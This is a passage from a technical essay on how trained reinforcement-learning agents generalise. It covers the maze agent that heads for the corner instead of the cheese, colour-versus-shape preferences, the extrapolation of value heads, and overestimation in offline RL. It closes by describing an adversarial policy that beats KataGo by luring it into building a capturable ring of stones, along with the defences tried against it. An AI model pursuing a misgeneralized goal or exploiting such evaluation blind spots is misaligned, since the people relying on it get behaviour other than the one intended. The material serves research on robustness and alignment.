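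Another researcher looked for the part of agent 5's network that leads it to the corner instead of the cheese. The researcher began with two mazes that differed by one wall. The path to the cheese led up in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. Its activations summed to a large number when the path to the cheese led up and a small one when it led elsewhere. Channel 73 did the same for paths leading right.

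The researcher then tested these channels at decision squares in 25-by-25 mazes. The table covers cases where channel 73's activations summed to more than 30.

| Position of the cheese | Agent went right | Moving right led to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 33% |

The signal predicts the agent's next move equally well in both kinds of maze. It also indicates the route to the cheese in the training mazes, but in the new ones it usually indicates the route to the corner, though the final layers still use it as a cue to go right. Decision squares in the training mazes were closer to the cheese on average, which probably explains some of the difference.

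This led to the forecast that setting channel 121 to zero should help the agent when the cheese is in the bottom right corner, because the agent seldom needs to go up to get there. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, the edit raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. This is good evidence that the channel makes the agent go up, but weaker evidence that it causes goal misgeneralization, because anything that discouraged upward moves would probably help in these mazes. Putting the cheese in the top left would be a useful comparison, since the same edit should then lower the success rate.

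Many other channels carry similar information. When the researcher set 16 important ones to zero, the agent's action probabilities changed a lot, but in the maze shown it would still have gone to the cheese. It is unclear why the "up" and "right" channels respond to the path to the corner. A forecaster can use these channels to predict the agent's next step, but can't predict which direction the channels will indicate in a new kind of maze.

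### Several goals or one reward function

Mini and colleagues see their results as support for shard theory, an account of how reinforcement learning shapes behaviour. On this account, a trained agent is best described as a collection of "shards", influences on its decisions that become active in particular contexts. Rewards strengthen whichever shards are active at the time. Since agent 5 was always rewarded for taking cheese near the corner, its tendency to seek cheese should be strongest in similar situations.

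Alternatively, the agent may approximately maximise a fixed reward function other than the one it trained on. The simplest version assigns fixed rewards to the cheese and the corner, both discounted by walking distance, but it cannot explain why the straight-line distance between them has such a strong effect. The researchers suggested a more elaborate version in which the agent gets some reward on every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would then be more attractive because fetching it would take the agent away from the corner for less time. The researchers doubted that this version would predict the agent's choices well but did not test it.

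In a 2023 forum discussion, one critic objected that the maze results don't rule out a reward function. An agent can act as if it maximises a reward without representing one internally, and it could still do so if a few distances affect its choices.

TurnTrout agreed that some reward function can be found for almost any behaviour after the fact. A function that gives 1 point for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else always fits. TurnTrout's argument was about prediction. Countless reward functions agree with the training reward in the training mazes and differ everywhere else. One, for example, rewards the agent for standing in the bottom left square of a new maze. Someone who knew only that the agent had learned one of these functions would have had little reason to expect it to go to the top right, but TurnTrout had predicted that it would tend to go there and then look for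 cheese more strongly.

A co-author of the work under discussion accepted that agreement with the training reward does not predict how a network will generalise, but objected that shard theory uses words such as "motivations" without defining them, which makes it hard to tell which results would contradict it. Shards might even turn out to be smaller agents, each with its own reward function. TurnTrout agreed that the theory needed more precision, but replied that a prediction can be checked even if the reasoning behind it is informal.

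Both objections have some merit. A theory that allows any number of shards, each active in any context, can also fit almost any behaviour. TurnTrout's forecast counts in favour of shard theory, but several readers made similar forecasts by assuming the agent had learned rules of thumb. A fairer test would allow both theories the same number of adjustable parameters, fit them to the agent's behaviour in the same mazes and compare their forecasts in others.

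Examining the agent's choices from more than one square per maze would also help. An agent with one fixed reward function should start or stop pursuing the cheese as it moves only if the remaining distances justify the change. An agent made of shards might also switch because different contexts activate different influences. The regressions cannot distinguish these cases because they use only one outcome per maze.

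### Whether better training would remove the pattern

A reader of the follow-up analysis doubted that the results would apply to stronger agents and suggested training DreamerV3 in the same mazes. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment as well as an actor and a critic. The reader was willing to bet at even odds that it would reach displaced cheese more than 90% of the time, and gave about a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. An agent that successful would leave few failures to predict from the three distances.

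TurnTrout would have been somewhat surprised by a figure above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. A lack of capacity does not seem to be the problem, because Agent 5 solves nearly every training maze, and so does a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even the agent that trained with cheese in a 15-by-15 region sometimes goes to the corner. The exchange ended without an experiment.

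DreamerV3's training data would have the same gap, because cheese would never appear far from the corner. Varying the cheese's position more seems a more reliable fix, and Langosco and colleagues' agents reached the cheese more often as the training region grew. The reader expected that adding cheese in the bottom right would be enough to produce an agent that almost always finds it. TurnTrout doubted that small changes would be enough, but thought that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares might work.

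They also disagreed about whether a more capable agent would plan its route to a single goal. TurnTrout argued that convolutional networks like agent 5's are poorly suited to search. Other architectures can learn to look ahead, as the Sokoban agents did. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a transformer, represents future optimal moves, and that its output depends heavily on these representations in certain positions. Three distances may therefore be enough to forecast much of what agent 5 does, but they would probably predict a planning agent's choices poorly.

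## How agents value objects and inputs they have never met

Cheese that has been moved still activates the channels that formed for cheese. But the agent can value an object it has never seen only by using features that formed for other things or weights that training never adjusted.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The yellow line had been at random positions in training, so the agent could not have used location as a proxy. It seemed to have learned the target's colour rather than its shape.

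Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The game shrinks each frame from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that went to whichever object was visible, and otherwise chose at random, would pick the gem about 65% of the time. The 89% still suggests a preference for the gem, but a weaker one than the figure alone would imply.

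The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that were always visible. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent played 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counts as a full preference.

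Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The same training procedure had produced agents with opposite preferences, and nearly all of them could still navigate well. (The paper plots each agent as a dot and does not count how many fall on each side.)

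The likely reason is how the image encodes colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. If an agent uses the green grid to find the yellow line, a green line gives the same signal in that grid and a red line gives none. The agent should prefer a green line to a yellow gem, and the gem to a red line. An agent that relies on the red grid should prefer a red line to the gem, and the gem to a green line.

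Further tests partly support this. The background textures are not equally strong in all three colours, which may have made the green grid more useful. With black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Shape also seems to matter to some agents. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

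The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. A yellow line looks identical in that grid, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. To the researchers' surprise, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. The extra green signal must have steered some agents away from the yellow line, although no target in training had contained green. Some agents may have learned to treat green as a sign of a wall, or their response to it may have depended on their initial weights.

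These experiments measured choices, not value estimates. But the same ambiguity arises for a critic trained on yellow lines, and a simple value head shows how the random seed can determine the outcome.

### What a linear value head does with a new feature

A typical value head computes V(x) = w·f(x) + b from the list of features f(x). The gradient of its squared error with respect to the weights w is

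2(V(x) − target) f(x)

Each update therefore adds some multiple of f(x) to the weights, where x is a state the agent visited. If the features themselves stay fixed, the weights after training are

w = w₀ + c₁f(x₁) + c₂f(x₂) + …

Here w₀ is the list of initial weights, and c₁, c₂ and so on are numbers that depend on the errors. The total change in the weights lies in the span of the training feature lists, which is the set of all lists you can make by scaling and adding them.

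Suppose a new object adds u to the features. Any such u splits into a part p inside the span and a part q at right angles to it. No update can change w·q, because every update is at right angles to q. The object therefore changes the value by

w·u = w·p + w₀·q

The first term is the new object's overlap with what the agent met in training. The second depends only on the initial weights.

For example, suppose a value head has three features, for yellow, line shape and gem shape, and nothing in the network responds to red. A yellow line is encoded as (1, 1, 0) and should add 2 points to the value. The initial weights are (0.2, 0, −0.5), so the line adds 0.2 points before training. Training adds the other 1.8, split equally between the two active features, which gives weights of (1.1, 0.9, −0.5). The gem weight stays at −0.5 because no gem appeared in training.

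| Object | Features | From overlap | From initial weights | Total | Total if the gem weight starts at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | (1, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Yellow gem | (1, 0, 1) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Red line | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Red gem | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The yellow gem and the red line each share half of the training object's features, so each gets 1 point from overlap. The initial weights determine which is worth more. With an initial gem weight of −0.5, the red line is worth more, and with +0.5, the yellow gem is, although both heads assign the yellow line the same value.

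Initial weights are usually much smaller than this, but a real head has hundreds of them. If a new object activates 100 untrained features with a strength of 1 each, and their weights are random with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast based only on the trained features would miss this part of the value.

The exact split assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer, scales the step for each weight separately, so its updates can leave the span. But Adam still never changes the weight of a feature that was zero in every training state.

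Weight decay changes the result more. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, and training doesn't restore the part outside the span. At 0.01% per update, 37% of that part remains after 10,000 updates and almost none after 100,000. The weights in the example then approach (1, 1, 0), except that the trained part also shrinks slightly. The agent values the yellow gem and the red line at 1 point each and the red gem at nothing, so a forecast based only on overlap would now be correct.

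Predicting how an agent will value a new object is harder when the trunk's features change during training. An early update may have added a direction that no longer corresponds to anything in the final network. The trunk also determines which features a new object activates, and a gem-shape feature that exists at the start may fade or merge with another because nothing in training keeps it separate. When the actor shares the trunk, its updates change the features too.

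There is a version of the argument for whole networks. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use a standard result for extremely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error with small steps. The output for a new input x* is

f(x*) = f₀(x*) + Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the untrained network, X the training inputs and Y their targets. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much an update on x′ changes the output for x. A new input therefore starts with its untrained value and receives corrections in proportion to its similarity to the training inputs. For a head on fixed features, Θ(x, x′) is f(x)·f(x′). In the first case, the yellow gem's untrained value is −0.3, its kernel with the yellow line is 1, and the line's kernel with itself is 2. The formula gives −0.3 + ½ × (2 − 0.2) = 0.6, as in the table.

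A PPO critic meets these conditions only loosely, because its network has finite width, its targets shift as the policy improves, and training stops well before convergence. Still, similar behaviour appears in ordinary networks. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examined the kernel of a digit classifier that had never seen the digits 5 to 9. Training separated the familiar digits clearly, but the unseen ones stayed mixed together. The paper concludes that extrapolation fails when a new input points in directions the training data did not fill, because such inputs receive only weak or ambiguous corrections.

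Whether an input is new in this sense depends on the features. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares networks trained on sin(x) between −π and π, including one that receives x and another that receives the pair (sin x, cos x). Their training losses are indistinguishable, but they continue the function differently outside that range. For the network that receives the pair, a distant x falls on the same circle as the training points, so it is not new. Similarly, a coin in an unusual place need not be new to a convolutional coin detector.

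### Straight lines far from the data

The span argument leaves open what happens when an input is very far from training. Two accounts give different answers.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks with ReLU activations, the common kind that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Any straight path eventually stays in one region, so the output along it eventually becomes linear. They also proved that, for wide two-layer networks trained on squared error, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the distance. In experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates, the output became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

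A value head's estimate may therefore keep rising or falling indefinitely beyond the edge of the training data. Suppose a critic takes the agent's distance from the goal as a numerical input and has trained on distances up to 100 steps, with a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.99. At 100 steps the true value is 3.66 and falls by about 0.037 per step. If the network continues that slope, its estimate reaches zero at about 200 steps and −3.7 at 300. The true value at 300 steps is 0.49, and it cannot be negative because the game has no negative rewards.

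Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of wide network, given enough data, extrapolates correctly if the true function is linear and the training inputs cover every direction. They also note that misleading correlations break the coverage condition, because some combinations of features are missing from the training data. The coin and end wall in CoinRun are an example of such a correlation.

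### Drift towards the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant close to the best single prediction for all the training data. For squared error, that prediction is the average of the training targets.

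The researchers tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

Their explanation applies something like the span argument to each layer. Training inputs produce activations that line up with the few directions each layer's weights respond to. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal shrinks through the later layers, and the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of input. In the networks they examined, the output with the signal removed was close to the best constant guess. They also proved parts of this for a simplified class of deep ReLU classifiers.

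In the experiment closest to a critic's task, a network predicted the reward for each of several options. The reward was 1 for naming an image's correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so an agent choosing the option with the highest prediction abstained more often.

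The drift looks cautious here only because the average reward for guessing is low. The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues studied finishes nearly every level, so the average value of the states it visits in training is high. If its critic drifted towards that average, it would give a high value to a scene in which the agent was completely lost. When they set the whole third layer to zero, the critic's output was of the same order as its average value, which is consistent with this mechanism.

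Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger activations than ordinary images and moved its output away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the images were blurred, but speckled noise made its estimates rise. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strongly activate a familiar feature, as when the background shape set off the coin detector in CoinRun. Kang and colleagues left policy-gradient methods and Q-learning to future work, so their experiments do not show how often a PPO critic drifts this way.

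### Distance and direction

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because they describe different changes to the input. In the three-feature head, for example, a yellow line with signals ten times the usual strength would add 20 points instead of 2, because the value grows in proportion to the signal. An object that activates neither trained feature would add nothing once weight decay had removed the initial weights.

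| Change to the input | Likely effect on the value | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar signals far stronger than in training | Continues in a straight line | ReLU network; inputs or activations that can grow without limit |
| Signals that overlap little with the trained weights | Drifts towards the average training target | High-dimensional input that does not strongly activate a trained feature |
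| Familiar signals at ordinary strength in a new combination | Depends on how training divided the credit | None; neither account makes a prediction |

Pixel values are bounded, which limits how strongly features can respond to a novel image, so the image mostly changes which features respond. Direct edits to activations have no such limit. Adding a steering vector with a coefficient of 20 moves them far along one direction, where a ReLU critic's output would eventually change linearly. The misplaced coin and the yellow gem belong in the last row of the table, where the most natural novel states also seem to fall.

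Later work found that layer normalization can prevent runaway estimates. For each input, it rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that adding it to a single layer is enough to keep the expected output of a very wide, fully trained network within a finite bound for any input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In tests with small networks on three simple functions, the ordinary network continued the trend at the edge of its data, while the outputs of the normalized ones soon levelled off.

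A bounded estimate can still be badly wrong. The guarantee that it is bounded also depends on how gradient descent sets the weights, since other weights that fit the data equally well can give outputs of any size, even with layer normalization.

Using several networks does not reliably reveal the errors either. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that, for a wave-like function, a model that had recovered the exact rule could use the training data alone to answer 56.3% of questions about distant points. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those same questions. Agreement between several critics about a novel state would therefore be weak evidence that their estimate is right, particularly if they share training data and architecture.

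### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Errors in unfamiliar cases do more damage when something selects the highest estimate. This is a central problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and cannot try anything new. Many offline methods learn action values Q(s, a) and train them towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers all actions a′ in the next state s′, including those that nobody tried there. The estimates for these actions are extrapolations, and the maximum favours whichever happens to be too high.

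Suppose the recorded play includes action A in the next state, and four other actions are untested.

| Action | Tested | True value | Estimate | Estimate after a penalty of 1.5 on untested actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | No | 4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| C | No | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| D | No | 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| E | No | 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The errors on the untested actions average zero, but the maximum is B's estimate of 6. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous state is therefore 5.94 instead of 4.95. The agent also learns to prefer B, even though B is worth less than A. More untested actions make this worse. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten errors averages about 1.5.

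The error can also compound. Suppose a state always leads back to itself without reward, so every action is worth zero. Let Q be the estimate for an action the agent has tested, and suppose the estimate for an untested action is always 1 point higher because the network treats the two similarly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tested action's target is 0.99 × (Q + 1), so Q keeps rising until it equals the target, at 99. An agent that could still play would try the untested action, receive no reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

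One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Another is to make the value estimates conservative by training the network to give untested actions lower values. In the table, subtracting 1.5 from each untested estimate makes A the highest-valued action again. But if B had really been worth 6, the same penalty would have ranked the best action below A.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to avoid this drawback by penalizing unfamiliar actions selectively. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models to remove noise from recorded data, one for actions and one for states. DOSER adds noise to an action, measures how well the action model reconstructs the original, and treats the action as unfamiliar if the error is large. A separate model then predicts the state the action would lead to.

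If an unfamiliar action leads to a state that is also unfamiliar, or that has a lower value than the state after the best familiar action, DOSER pushes the action's estimated value down towards the lowest possible return. If the state is familiar and at least as valuable, DOSER adds a bonus that depends on the difference between the two states' values. On D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, DOSER matched or beat earlier methods, and its advantage was clearest on data from mediocre play.

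The method can benefit from unfamiliar actions without relying on value estimates for unfamiliar states. It can count an action as beneficial only if the action leads back to states covered by the data, where the critic's estimates have some support. This depends on the model that predicts the next state, which may be wrong about untried actions.

Zhao found a related weakness in agents that plan by generating their own target states. Most of these agents accepted targets they could never reach. Training a separate evaluator to reject such targets substantially improved performance in several kinds of planning agent.

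The standard PPO critic does not have this particular problem, because its targets come from actions the agent took and involve no maximum over untested actions. The problem returns when a researcher or search procedure uses the critic to pick the best of many novel states.

### Go positions that a superhuman program misjudged

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is the clearest example of a strong value head failing in this way. It has a policy head and a value head that estimates its chance of winning, and it uses both to search ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs.

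The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

Neither account of extrapolation predicts these readings. KataGo trains by playing against itself, so it wins about half its games, and a drift towards the average would bring the estimate to around 50%. The signals are not obviously stronger than usual either, because the board contains only ordinary stones in legal positions. Their combination is unusual, as with the coin and the wall. The researchers compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The network's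 activations barely differed up to layer 25, but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. This suggests where the misjudgement arises but does not explain it.

Looking ahead helps surprisingly little. At 10 million simulated positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. More search made its evaluation of decisive positions more accurate. But the search scores most future positions with the same value head, so the error persists until the capture is close enough for the search to find directly.

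The adversary found these positions because its training rewarded it for beating KataGo, which amounts to a long search for positions that KataGo overvalues. The result shows that a value head can be almost certain and completely wrong in positions reachable by legal play, but it is little evidence of how often the estimate fails in unusual positions that nobody selected to make it fail. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

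In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only a little search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with more search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences, each against a newly trained adversary.

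| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| A further year of training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and an adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds, with the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The second defence made attacks harder, but the adversary from the final round still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

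KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks evaluate whether a group of stones is safe using a local rule that fails for large groups. But a transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly, also misevaluated ring positions, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. This is evidence against the convolutional design being the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely have to evaluate such groups correctly.

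Most of these figures are win rates, which depend on the policy and the search as well as the value head, but they still give some idea of how narrowly a correction can apply. The later adversaries mostly used new variants of the ring, with a different size or a different group of stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants in much the same way. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but that learning did not carry over reliably to the new variants.
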